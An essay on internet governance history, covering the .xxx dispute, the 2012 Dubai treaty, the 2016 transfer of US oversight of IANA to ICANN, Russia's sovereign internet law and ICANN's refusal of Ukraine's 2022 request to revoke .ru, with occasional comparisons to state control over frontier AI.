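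ICANN's board gave the .XXX domain final approval on 18 March 2011, by nine votes to three with four abstentions, according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content*. In ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011), the board recorded that it had consulted the governments' committee in good faith without reaching a mutually acceptable solution. Lawrence Strickling, then head of NTIA, complained that ICANN had ignored "the clear advice of governments worldwide". The advice was less clear than he claimed. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Why ICANN's approval of the XXX domain is an important precedent* (2011), the committee had expressed strong dislike of the domain but stopped short of advising against it, leaving the board to take the blame if it refused.

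Strickling could still have kept .xxx out of the root, but the domain was added. Domain Incite's *US upset with ICANN over .xxx* had reported that few observers expected him to block it, and quoted Mueller's warning that interference would "completely kill ICANN" and invite governments to take control of the naming system.

### Does a veto do harm if nobody uses it?

Defenders of American oversight argued that the United States had been a neutral steward and had never abused its authority. If they were right, other governments had lost nothing in practice, and the veto should not have damaged the steward's legitimacy.

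The order of events counts against this, because the working group had identified unilateral control as a problem before Gallagher wrote his letter. The American position was therefore already causing resentment when the United States had not used its veto. The letter then weakened the claim that the United States was neutral. That August the Internet Governance Project circulated a response on the Politech mailing list, arguing that the letter called American neutrality into question. Mueller's later comment that the record of neutrality is "not quite true" is based on the same case.

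The veto also made it hard for ICANN to make any decision that others would see as its own. Congressional Quarterly observed that rejecting .xxx after supporting it would look to many countries like obedience to Washington. Cerf said, "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't." The board may have had good reasons to reject the application, and several other governments wanted it to, but foreign observers could not tell whether it had acted on those reasons.

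But the harm had limits. In the .xxx dispute, most foreign governments complained that ICANN had not consulted them, and few objected to the American intervention. In November 2005 a Swedish state secretary, an official ranking just below a minister, wrote a letter that praised the process of making ICANN independent of the American government and also asked for a delay over .xxx. The European shift in September came seven weeks after Gallagher's letter, but Hendon attributes it to discussions among European officials and does not mention .xxx. The United States still had the veto in 2014, but the Centre for Internet & Society, a strong critic of American influence, concedes that complaints about ICANN's legitimacy had largely died down by then and that, as far as it knew, no government had walked out.

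On balance, the veto did damage the United States' legitimacy, and the one time officials considered using it did more damage. The governments that objected still complied, because leaving the shared root would have hurt them more than staying. By 2011 the United States could also hardly use the veto, since blocking .xxx might have destroyed the institution through which it exercised its influence. A state that could switch off other countries' access to frontier AI would probably face the same distrust, even if it promised never to do so. Those countries might tolerate the arrangement for less time, because rival AI models can coexist, unlike rival roots.

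### Dubai, December 2012

The Internet Governance Forum did not resolve the question of American control. Huston writes that a 2011 meeting of India, Brazil and South Africa produced a proposal for a UN committee on internet policy. A larger confrontation came in 2012, when members of the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic.

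Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states circulated a proposal that would have given all governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. They withdrew it during the conference, and the final treaty did not mention ICANN or the root. Four milder provisions caused the break:

- An article on security committed states to try to keep international networks secure and robust. Opponents feared that governments would cite it to justify controlling traffic.
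- An article on spam asked states to try to limit unsolicited bulk messages. Opponents replied that nobody can identify spam without looking at content, which the treaty was not supposed to cover.
- A sentence in the preamble recognized a right of states to have access to international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, had an obvious interest in it.
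- A non-binding resolution repeated the Tunis sentence about the equal role of governments and invited states to discuss internet policy within the ITU.

The ITU normally decides by consensus, but the sentence on access went to a vote and passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. At the end of the conference, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so.

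The division followed region more closely than regime type. None of the European Union's 27 members signed, and neither did the United States, Canada, Australia or Japan. Russia, China and most African and Arab states signed, though some African states, including Kenya, did not. Latin America and Asia were split. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, South Korea and Indonesia signed, while Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, India and the Philippines did not. Most authoritarian governments at the conference signed and most rich democracies refused, but the 89 signatories also included democracies, among them Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and South Africa. A refusal was not necessarily a vote for American oversight, since some delegations wanted to consult their capitals first, and India had backed the idea of a UN committee only a year earlier.

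### Why neither side could impose its model

The states that wanted intergovernmental control had a majority at the ITU, but they could not use it to take control of the root. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, and the 55 that did not sign remained under the rules of 1988. ICANN, most root server operators and the company that published the root zone were in the United States, where the majority could not compel them. A separate root for the 89 signatories would have risked cutting them off from much of the internet's content and commerce. They also had no agreed replacement. The working group had needed three different designs to accommodate the supporters of government leadership, and many states that signed in Dubai had only a general wish for more equality.

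The United States and its allies could defend the existing system without winning votes, because nothing would change unless Washington agreed. But they could not make other governments accept the system as legitimate, and the objectors could reopen the question at every UN meeting on the subject. The objectors could also exploit a contradiction in the American position, because American diplomats were opposing government control of the internet while their own government supervised ICANN and controlled the root zone file. In his 2024 speech, Mueller argues that the Dubai dispute forced the United States to confront this contradiction. The Snowden disclosures of 2013 added to the embarrassment.

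Both sides therefore kept the Internet Governance Forum, the one institution that neither had reason to fear. Governments had first given it a five-year mandate, then extended it for another five years and later for ten. In December 2025, at the twenty-year review of the summit, they made the mandate permanent. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, credit the summit with avoiding a global treaty and any attempt to centralize rule-making, but add that critics have long faulted it for producing few tangible results. The review also called for a stronger secretariat and a separate track for governments within the forum. It reaffirmed "enhanced cooperation", the phrase Hendon had thought of twenty years earlier, but created no institution to carry it out.

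## How the United States gave up its oversight role, 2013 to 2016

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, had copied. They revealed American surveillance of internet traffic on a very large scale. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who took part in the reforms that followed, noted in a 2022 retrospective that the surveillance had nothing to do with ICANN. But it weakened trust in the United States as the internet's steward, and few foreign officials cared that ICANN was not involved.

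Milton Mueller dates the American change of mind to the Dubai conference, some months before Snowden's disclosures. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, he said that criticism at the conference "somehow" convinced the Obama administration to keep the 1998 promise, but he did not explain how officials reached the decision. He said the disclosures then made an American exit more popular with civil society groups and with governments such as Brazil's.

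### Montevideo and São Paulo

On 7 October 2013 the leaders of ten organizations that run the internet's technical infrastructure met in Uruguay. The organizations were ICANN, the five regional address registries, the IETF, the Internet Architecture Board, the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Consortium. In the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (W3C, 2013), the leaders expressed strong concern about surveillance, warned against splitting the internet along national lines, and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". They also said that all governments should take part on an equal footing.

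Diplomats had been making similar demands for ten years, but these came from the people who did the technical work. ICANN performed the IANA functions under an American contract, so its chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, was in effect calling for an end to his overseer's special role. The United States could no longer claim to be protecting the technical community from governments if that community wanted the arrangement to change.

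The same month, Chehadé met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and they announced a conference on the future of internet governance. NETmundial took place in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April 2014. About 1,480 people from 97 countries took part, some remotely, according to RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes With Multistakeholder Statement*. Mueller remembers that governments, civil society and business had separate microphone queues that took turns, so ministers had to wait like everyone else.

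By then the United States had announced that it would give up its oversight role. The participants' final statement, NETmundial (2014), welcomed the announcement and set September 2015 as the target for completing the handover. It also called for ICANN to become "a truly international and global organization" and for people outside ICANN's own community to be included in discussing the new safeguards.

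Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than "Rough Consensus"*, reported that Russia, Cuba and India nevertheless refused to support the meeting's statement. Russia complained that the organizers had neglected its proposals for a UN or ITU mechanism. Civil society groups dissented too, but mainly because they wanted stronger condemnation of surveillance and a commitment to net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

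Brazil had shifted its position further than Russia. It had spoken for the supporters of intergovernmental control in 2005 and had signed the Dubai treaty, but Rousseff now told the conference that she saw no opposition between multilateral and multistakeholder governance. She argued that the opposite of multilateral was unilateral, and that a unilateral internet was "untenable". Mueller summarizes Brazil's view as accepting a multistakeholder body if the United States gave up its special place in it. Brazil could therefore accept a steward that was not a state, while Russia would still object even if the United States gave up its role.

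### What the United States still controlled

By 2014, ICANN decided on each change to the root zone, NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures, and Verisign, which had succeeded Network Solutions, edited the file. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) described the agency's role as "largely clerical". NTIA had no operational role in distributing addresses or registering protocol numbers.

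Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* reports no recorded case in which NTIA refused to validate a change ICANN decided on. NTIA came closest in the .xxx dispute, when officials considered keeping that domain out.

The contract gave the government more influence than the checking did, because ICANN periodically needed the contract renewed. Many people in ICANN's community also relied on NTIA to step in if the board behaved badly. Mueller told Hendrix that ICANN had avoided real accountability for years. He said it had held elections for some board seats, isolated the critics who won them, and then abolished the elections. The United States cited distrust of ICANN as one reason for staying in charge. If NTIA left, someone else would have to restrain the board.

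### The announcement of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to transfer its role to "the global multistakeholder community". It asked ICANN to bring together the interested groups and develop a proposal, which had to have broad community support and satisfy four principles:

- It should support and enhance the multistakeholder model.
- The naming system had to remain secure, stable and resilient.
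- The proposal should meet the needs of the customers and partners who relied on the IANA functions around the world.
- It should keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would not accept a proposal that replaced its role with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". It cited resolutions by both houses of Congress supporting multistakeholder governance. Nothing would change until a proposal was ready, and the contract would run to 30 September 2015.

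NTIA offered to end the US government's oversight role but would not accept a government-led replacement. This ruled out three of the working group's four models from the start. It also meant that the handover could address only one of the complaints from 2005, the inequality among states.

The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, still welcomed the announcement. In a statement carried by CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), he supported governance free from regulation by any one government. The ITU was the most obvious candidate for the role that NTIA had just ruled out, so his approval suggests that equality among states mattered a great deal to some supporters of the UN system, even when the United States set the terms.

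ICANN's own community was more anxious. Drazek and colleagues recall that the announcement surprised most of it, and that many people doubted whether ICANN was ready to operate on its own. Mueller warned at the time that the community would need "countervailing forces" to keep ICANN in check.

### Two years of drafting

Different groups decided who would perform the IANA functions and how the community could control ICANN. A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities handled the first question and asked the users of each function to write their own plan.

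The regional registries that distribute addresses and the engineers who use the protocol registers finished their plans in January 2015. Neither group had depended much on NTIA, and both proposed to keep working with ICANN under their own agreements.

The plan for domain names took longer to settle. The drafters had to decide who could replace ICANN for poor work if it both made policy for names and maintained the root zone, and no outsider held a contract with it. Their first draft, in December 2014, proposed a new company to hold the contract in place of the American government. After many critical comments, they published four options. Two would have put the power to choose the operator outside ICANN, in a company or a trust, and two would have kept it inside ICANN under stronger rules. In June 2015 they settled on a compromise in which ICANN would keep the work but move it into a separate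 legal entity.

The accountability track began at ICANN's meeting in London in June 2014, when the groups that make policy for domains such as .com issued their first joint statement. They demanded a way to hold ICANN's board accountable once NTIA's oversight ended. ICANN's community then formed a working group, which separated the reforms needed before the handover from those that could follow later.

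The working group tested its ideas against 38 hypothetical crises, such as insolvency, a hostile lawsuit, a new national law or an attempt by governments to capture ICANN. Another was ICANN canceling a 2009 agreement with the Commerce Department that provided for regular outside reviews of its performance. To guard against this, the group had the reviews written into ICANN's bylaws.

Both tracks took longer than planned, so in August 2015 NTIA extended the contract by a year and kept the option of extending it by up to three more years. The naming plan depended on the accountability reforms, which went through three drafts and a supplement before the working group finished in February 2016. ICANN's board sent the complete package to NTIA from Marrakech on 10 March 2016.

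### The separate operator and the right to replace it

The separate entity is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate that ICANN controls. It has performed the IANA functions since the handover. A committee of its customers monitors its work on names against agreed standards, such as how quickly it must process requests. The regional registries have a service agreement with ICANN for addresses, and the IETF has one for protocol numbers.

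If PTI performs badly on names, the customers can escalate the matter in steps. The community reviews the naming function periodically and can call a special review. A review may lead to a working group on separation, which can recommend moving the function to another operator. An article in ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* covers this process. ICANN's board can reject a recommendation, but the community can make it reconsider.

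Verisign continued to publish the root zone, now under an eight-year contract with ICANN instead of an agreement with the government. After the first three years, the community could require ICANN to find another company.

Under American oversight, a dissatisfied government could only complain or break up the internet by setting up its own root. The right to move the functions means that the customers can in principle replace the operator and keep the single list, although no government can do so alone.

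### The Empowered Community

The main restraint on ICANN's board is the Empowered Community, a nonprofit association under California law. Three of its five members are the groups responsible for internet addresses, country domains, and generic domains such as .com. The other two are the committee for individual users and the Governmental Advisory Committee. Other bodies nominate ICANN's directors, apart from the president, and the association formally appoints them and can remove them. It can also reject budgets and plans, block changes to the bylaws, inspect records, and go to court if the board defies it.

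An objection has to attract wider support at each stage. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, an attempt to reject a budget proceeds as follows:

1. Someone petitions one of the five groups within 21 days of the board's notice.
2. If that group accepts the petition, it has seven days to find a second group to support it.
3. ICANN convenes a public forum where the board, its staff and the community discuss the matter.
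4. Each group then has 21 days to support the rejection, object or abstain.

The number of groups that must agree depends on the action.

| Action | Groups that must support it | Most objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or a strategic plan | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Remove the whole board, except the president | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | usually 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws | usually 3 of 5 | 1 |

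The community can also start an independent review, usually with the support of three groups. Outside panellists then judge whether ICANN has exceeded its mission or broken its bylaws. The ruling in the .xxx case had been only advisory, but NTIA explained that the community could now enforce a panel's decisions in court.

The Empowered Community has approved changes to fundamental bylaws, most recently in July 2026, but has never overturned a board decision. In June 2025 the users' committee challenged the postponement of a review of ICANN's accountability, one of the reviews the reformers had put into the bylaws. The country-domain group shared the committee's concern but preferred a pause, and no other group supported the petition. In June 2026 the users' committee tried to block a bylaw change it believed would formalize the delays, and again no other group joined it.

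Drazek and colleagues, writing before those petitions, attributed the lack of challenges to careful design. They argued that the board avoids decisions that the community might overturn. They cite the proposed sale of the company that runs .org, which ICANN stopped after strong public opposition. But California's attorney general had also intervened, so the case does not prove that the Empowered Community deterred the board. The failed petitions of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the Empowered Community is a safeguard against an extreme breach of the rules but is much less useful against slow neglect.

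### How far governments can press ICANN

The reforms kept governments in an advisory role. Government officials still cannot serve as voting members of ICANN's board, and the board can still reject the Governmental Advisory Committee's advice. But that advice has more weight when no committee member formally objects to it.

The drafters argued for a long time about how much weight government advice should have. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) would have required a two-thirds vote for the board to go against it. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that this would give governments a privileged position they had never had. The November 2015 draft kept the two-thirds threshold, but the final text, ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), lowered it to 60 percent and applied it only to advice without formal objections.

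The difference in votes is small. On a board of 16, a simple majority is 9 members, 60 percent is 10, and two thirds is 11. If the new rule had been in force in 2011 and the committee had given consensus advice against .xxx, the nine votes that approved the domain would have been one too few.

The definition of consensus matters more, because under the new rule any single government can deprive the committee's advice of its special status by objecting. Reformers had worried that the committee might start deciding by majority, which would let a bloc of governments put pressure on the board over the objections of the rest. Every member of the committee, including the United States, kept the power to object. The board must still explain a rejection and try in good faith to find a solution acceptable to both sides.

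The committee can join in the Empowered Community's decisions, but the reformers also barred it from doing so when the community is challenging something the board did on the committee's own consensus advice. Otherwise governments could influence a decision and then help to protect it. Several governments resented this exclusion and filed a minority statement. In Marrakech the committee did not endorse the accountability proposal and agreed only not to object to sending it to ICANN's board.

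BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* argues that the procedure still gives governments bargaining power, because the board must use time, votes and goodwill to reject their advice. The board may change a proposal early to avoid a confrontation, and outsiders will not know whether it did so for that reason or because it was persuaded.

### The fight in Washington

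The plan had opponents in Congress from the beginning. In June 2015 the House of Representatives passed the DOTCOM Act, which would have secured congressional oversight of any handover, but it did not become law. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the Republican opposition in 2016. According to Georgia Tech, opponents emphasized that the United States had invented the internet and paid for its early development. They argued that it had a duty to protect free expression from China, Russia and Iran.

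The administration used the same fear to argue for ending US oversight. NTIA described its role as a long-standing "source of irritation to foreign governments" that had led some of them to call for UN control, and predicted that those calls would intensify if the United States broke its promise to give up the role. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and others signed a letter supporting the plan, and Human Rights Watch also backed it.

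NTIA's argument is good evidence that foreign objections had an effect. Nobody forced the United States to give up control, and the objectors never set up a working alternative to the root. But their objections made American control a diplomatic burden, and American officials judged that keeping it put the multistakeholder model at greater risk than giving it up. NTIA did have reason to stress the danger of UN control, though, because it was trying to persuade a sceptical Congress.

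Opponents also objected that, under the Constitution, only Congress may dispose of federal property. The legal analysis in the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* found it unlikely that the root zone file or the naming system was government property. The government did own a contractual right to have the work done. The analysis concluded that letting the agreements expire would not dispose of that right, and that NTIA had the authority to dispose of it in any case.

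On 28 September 2016, two days before the contract ended, the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada asked a federal court to stop the handover. They repeated the property argument and added that American withdrawal would endanger free speech online. The Internet Society and other organizations filed a brief against them. A judge in Texas heard the case on 30 September and refused a temporary restraining order. The contract expired that night, ending American oversight of the root.

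The outcome depended on one administration's willingness to let a contract lapse. As late as 31 August, NTIA sent ICANN formal notice reserving the right to extend the contract for a year if a serious obstacle appeared. Foreign governments could influence the decision but not force it, and a different administration might have kept the oversight role.

### Confidence in ICANN after the handover

The best evidence on whether people regarded the new arrangement as legitimate comes from two surveys by Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*. They measured legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they had in ICANN.

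For the main survey, they interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance between October 2018 and July 2019. These included all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff members, 305 randomly selected participants in its policy work, and 62 informed outsiders who followed internet governance but did not take part in ICANN. About 41 percent of the participants they approached agreed to an interview. On a scale from 0 (very low confidence) to 4 (very high), the averages were:

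| Group | Average confidence in ICANN (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3.11 |
| Board | 3.00 |
| Participants in ICANN's policy work | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 |

Government representatives' confidence in ICANN averaged 2.58, above the averages for business (2.39 to 2.45), engineers (2.42) and civil society (2.39), although the differences were not statistically significant. Jongen and Scholte had expected government representatives to have less confidence than others, since ICANN gives them a secondary role. Insiders from Russia and Central Asia had the lowest regional average, at 2.05, but there were few of them. ICANN insiders' average confidence in the ITU, which many governments had preferred, was 1.50.

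These insiders had chosen to work within ICANN, so the second survey is a useful check on their views. It covered 860 leaders in politics, government administration, business, the media, research and civil society. They came from six countries (Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States) and from international organizations. On a scale from 0 to 3, ICANN averaged 1.70, fifth among fourteen global institutions and slightly ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Government officials gave it 1.78. But almost half of the leaders had no opinion or did not answer.

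Surprisingly, Russian leaders who gave a rating averaged 1.91, almost as high as the Americans at 1.93, while South Africans averaged 1.29 and Filipinos 1.27. More than half of the Russians gave no rating, and those who did were not setting foreign policy. The Russian government had opposed ICANN for years and continued to do so.

The surveys therefore suggest that, a few years after the handover, officials who worked with ICANN had about as much confidence in it as anyone else surveyed, and that confidence did not differ greatly between participants from rich and poor regions. Jongen and Scholte have no comparable figures from before 2016, so they cannot tell whether American withdrawal raised confidence. An official's personal confidence also does not commit a government. China was not among the six countries in the survey of leaders.

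### The .amazon dispute

The dispute over .amazon tested governments' influence more directly. The American retailer Amazon applied for the domain in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected to a company controlling the name of a region that they and their neighbours share. The United States at first opposed advice against the application, but it stopped objecting in 2013, which allowed the governments' committee to advise by consensus that the application should not proceed. ICANN's board accepted the advice in 2014.

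Amazon took the case to independent review and won in 2017. The panel faulted the board for deferring to governments without judging the merits itself. After further talks with the South American governments failed, the board let the application proceed in 2019.

The dispute began under American oversight and ended after it. In 2014 the governments' advice was in effect a veto, but five years later ICANN's board overrode the states most concerned, and no American official had to approve the decision. The South American governments lost to a large American company at an institution based in California, so the outcome is unlikely to have convinced them that the balance of influence had changed much. They still took part in ICANN afterward, and the internet kept a single root.

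### Mueller's verdict

In his 2025 history of the handover, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, Mueller blames the long delay partly on ICANN. He argues that its early instability and lack of accountability gave the United States a reason to keep its oversight role. In his view, this continued oversight compromised the original idea of a system independent of states, and the 2016 reforms largely restored it (Internet Governance Project, *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, 2025).

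Mueller calls this a "moderately happy ending", but he criticizes ICANN's slow policymaking, its late response to European privacy law, and the influence American authorities still have over it because it is based in the United States. He campaigned for many of the reforms he describes, and he generally prefers non-state governance. His strongest evidence is that since 2016 ICANN has resisted pressure to use the root as a weapon. His claim that the system is legitimate is weaker because, as Drazek and colleagues acknowledge, some governments still want a treaty organization to perform the IANA functions.

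### Did the United States give up anything important?

A sceptic could argue that the handover was easy because it transferred so little. NTIA checked paperwork and had never refused a change. Before the handover, ICANN and Verisign spent 90 days running the old system alongside a new one that lacked NTIA's approval step, and the two produced identical root zone files. Ordinary users noticed no difference in October 2016. ICANN stayed in California, subject to American law, and Verisign, an American company, continued to publish the root. The United States also obtained a written assurance that nobody would change .gov or .mil without its consent.

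The United States lost both the contract and the veto, so these points, though true, understate what it gave up. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, observed in 2014 that a single government's role had caused concern for more than a decade even though it had not been particularly "hands-on". Cruz and the four states tried to keep that role, which also suggests that opponents at home thought it had some value.

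The sceptic is still right that the handover was possible because the United States had little to lose. By 2014 it could hardly use its veto, and keeping it was increasingly harming relations with other governments. It could also choose its successor and exclude the one it most feared. Even so, the handover came 18 years after the United States first promised it.

A state that gave up final control over frontier AI would lose far more than the United States did in 2016. Control of the most capable models could bring military and economic advantages that control of a list of domain names never did, and the state could use it against a rival without destroying its value. The 2016 handover shows that a powerful state can surrender a stewardship that other governments resent, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a state that still finds its control useful. Governments deciding whether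 to accept a temporary AI steward would have good reason to ask for a binding handover date and a named successor at the start, while their consent still gives them some bargaining power.

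## Russia's preparations to leave the shared internet, and Ukraine's request to cut it off

The end of American oversight in 2016 did not reassure the Russian government. Its Security Council had long seen the root as a threat because ICANN, an American organization, controlled it, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026). In 2019 Russia passed the "sovereign internet" law. Its official purpose was to keep the Russian part of the internet working if the rest of the world cut it off. The government has since used the law's powers mainly to decide what people inside Russia can read.

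### What the 2019 law requires

President Vladimir Putin signed the law in May 2019, two months after thousands of people protested against the bill, and most of it took effect on 1 November. Its sponsors justified it by citing the "aggressive nature" of the 2018 American cybersecurity strategy, in which the United States accused Russia of cyberattacks and promised to punish attackers. Lindenau (2019) reported that Leonid Levin, who chaired the lower house's information committee, told delegates the aim was a reliable internet that would survive a massive hacker attack.

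Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, identifies three main parts.

- **Equipment at network operators.** Every internet provider must install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials as TSPU, which Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, controls. It examines each packet of data and can block it, slow it down or send it by another route.
- **Central control of traffic.** If Roskomnadzor finds a threat to the network's integrity, stability or security, it can take over routing and forbid providers to send messages through networks abroad. Owners of cables that cross the border must report what the lines are for.
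- **A national naming system.** Russia keeps its own copies of the root servers, and providers have had to use the national system since January 2021.

Only the third part deals directly with the root. A resolver on the national system can look up .ru in a Russian copy of the root zone instead of querying a root server run from abroad. Russian names would therefore still work for the system's users if someone deleted .ru from the shared root zone. The authorities put the number of users at a million a day in July 2022, a small share of a country with 136 million people online by the end of 2025.

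Since December 2019 the Russian authorities have held at least seven drills, some of which reportedly simulated disconnection from the global internet. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes one in December 2024, when people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to foreign sites and most VPNs (services that route traffic through another country to get round blocks). Some also could not order a taxi through a Russian app. The government has not published the results of the drills, so outsiders cannot tell whether the whole country's internet could run in isolation.

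### Protection from abroad or control at home

A country preparing for disconnection needs a copy of the DNS root and domestic routes and servers, but it does not need a filter on every user's connection. Before 2019, each Russian provider blocked the sites on a public blacklist itself. Roskomnadzor can now block a site centrally without listing it, and providers who repeatedly break the rules on the filtering equipment risk up to three years in prison.

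Roskomnadzor first acknowledged using the equipment for censorship in March 2021, when it slowed Twitter. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and researchers have since counted at least 418 blocked news sites. It began slowing YouTube in 2024. By February 2025, YouTube's traffic in Russia had fallen by 80 percent, according to *The Great Russian Firewall*, published by the Polish research institute OSW.

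The national naming system has been a weaker tool. In February 2026, at least 13 sites, including WhatsApp, Facebook and Deutsche Welle, disappeared from its records. Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026) called this the first documented mass deletion. Complaints about YouTube, which had also disappeared, rose only modestly, and people could still reach it through other Russian resolvers or a VPN.

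Shutdowns of mobile internet have affected far more people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2025 that software in the filtering equipment could block every site except those on an approved list, but that the authorities were not yet using this function. CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026) reported that such lists restricted more than 60 percent of mobile sessions in the first half of 2026. In August the digital ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses. The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reported that the Federal Security Service (FSB) had already approved the plan, which officials intended as a measure against VPNs and banned content.

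Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that the VPN company Amnezia recorded 80 internet disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, most often on mobile networks. Wired connections often keep working during such disruptions.

Officials usually explain the mobile shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones. This is plausible in some border regions, but it does not explain the blocking of news sites or the shutdowns during protests in Bashkortostan and Yakutia in 2024. A decree on central control, in force since 1 March 2026, also has mixed purposes. Its triggers include cyberattacks and the loss of access to foreign networks, according to The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025). But Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet* gives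 the official reason as security, "including during the 2026 State Duma elections".

The fear of being cut off was more than a pretext, however. After the invasion, Microsoft, Amazon and Google limited their cloud business with Russian companies. Some foreign firms also stopped issuing certificates to Russian websites, to comply with sanctions. A certificate proves to a browser that a site is genuine and lets the two encrypt their traffic. Russia set up its own certificate authority, but the only common browsers that trust it are the Russian ones, Yandex and Atom. So Russia lost foreign services it depended on, although nobody removed it from the root.

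### Ukraine's request of February 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive. Fedorov (2022) asked for three things:

1. ICANN should revoke .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic equivalent) and .su, the old Soviet domain, permanently or temporarily.
2. It should help to revoke the certificates of sites under those domains.
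3. It should shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, the regional address registry, to withdraw Russian members' right to use their internet addresses. He hoped these measures would stop propaganda and lead people to more reliable sources.

Russia had said it feared this kind of disconnection, and the government requesting it had an exceptionally strong moral case. Marby refused on 2 March. In his letter, which OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces, he explained that ICANN changes a country's domain at the request of authorized parties in that country, and that its policies do not allow it to disconnect one on its own initiative. ICANN does not issue certificates, and independent organizations operate the root servers.

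Marby also objected on principle, writing that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting at one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system. He added that Russians needed broad access to the internet to find reliable information. Grossman (2022), in *Update needed*, agrees with the refusal but points out that ICANN decided without consulting governments or a UN committee.

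RIPE NCC refused Ukraine's request on 10 March. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, condemned the violence but wrote that the registry had no mandate to withdraw addresses and could not act alone under Dutch law and its community's policies. RIPE NCC (2022) also doubted that the measure would work. The registry records who holds which addresses, but network operators decide how to route traffic, so deleting the records would probably not have interrupted Russian traffic at once. Deleting them would also have made it harder for operators everywhere to see where traffic came from, including traffic they might want to block.

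The other measures would have worked poorly too. Deleting .ru would have hidden all its sites, including those critical of the government, from most of the world. Inside Russia, the national copy of the root might have kept state media available to people who used that copy. Foreign sites under .com would have kept their names, so some experts overstated the effect of deleting domains when they warned that the plan would leave Russians alone with their government's propaganda.

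### Does neutrality protect the aggressor?

RIPE NCC's board had already declared its neutrality on 1 March. It said that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication, and that the registry would take all lawful steps to serve every member without interruption (Kaufmann, 2022, *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*).

Niels ten Oever, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected on the registry's mailing list. He pointed out that the war was already affecting communication, since Russian forces had just bombed Kyiv's television tower. The Russian military had also registered network numbers, so the registry was helping to connect an army that was attacking civilian infrastructure. He argued that human rights could not justify this, because they belong to individuals and communities, not governments. He also thought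 the board's idea of neutrality assumed two sides of equal power, and he quoted Desmond Tutu's remark that people who stay neutral in situations of injustice have chosen the oppressor's side.

Some Ukrainians felt abandoned. *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access* (Teelucksingh, 2022) quotes a message from Oksana Prykhodko in Kyiv, who wrote that Elon Musk had sent satellite terminals for the shelters while ICANN and RIPE NCC had given no real support. RIPE NCC did promise that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses over unpaid bills. It later offered to lock members' address records against fraudulent requests, but it would not exclude Russians from the discussion about making the lock permanent.

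Ten Oever is right that continuing to serve both sides is a choice with consequences, and that the stronger side may gain more from it. His argument is less persuasive as a case for Fedorov's measures, which would have hurt ordinary users more reliably than the Russian army. He suggested that the board, rather than judge the war itself, could have admitted that it lacked the expertise and named a government or other body whose guidance it would follow. But any body it named would have been unacceptable to someone, and governments had failed for twenty years to agree on one.

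In *More than Names and Numbers?*, Lischewski (2022) traces the disagreement to two ideas of legitimacy. Engineers trust an institution that is neutral and works well, while governments and many lawyers want states represented in its decisions. She reports one commentator's view that granting Ukraine's request would have been "institutional suicide" for ICANN. But she expected a single abstract principle of neutrality to be fragile, and wanted wider participation in such political decisions. The refusal was still useful evidence for governments that distrusted ICANN, because an organization in California had declined to use the root against Russia when most Western opinion was on Ukraine's side.

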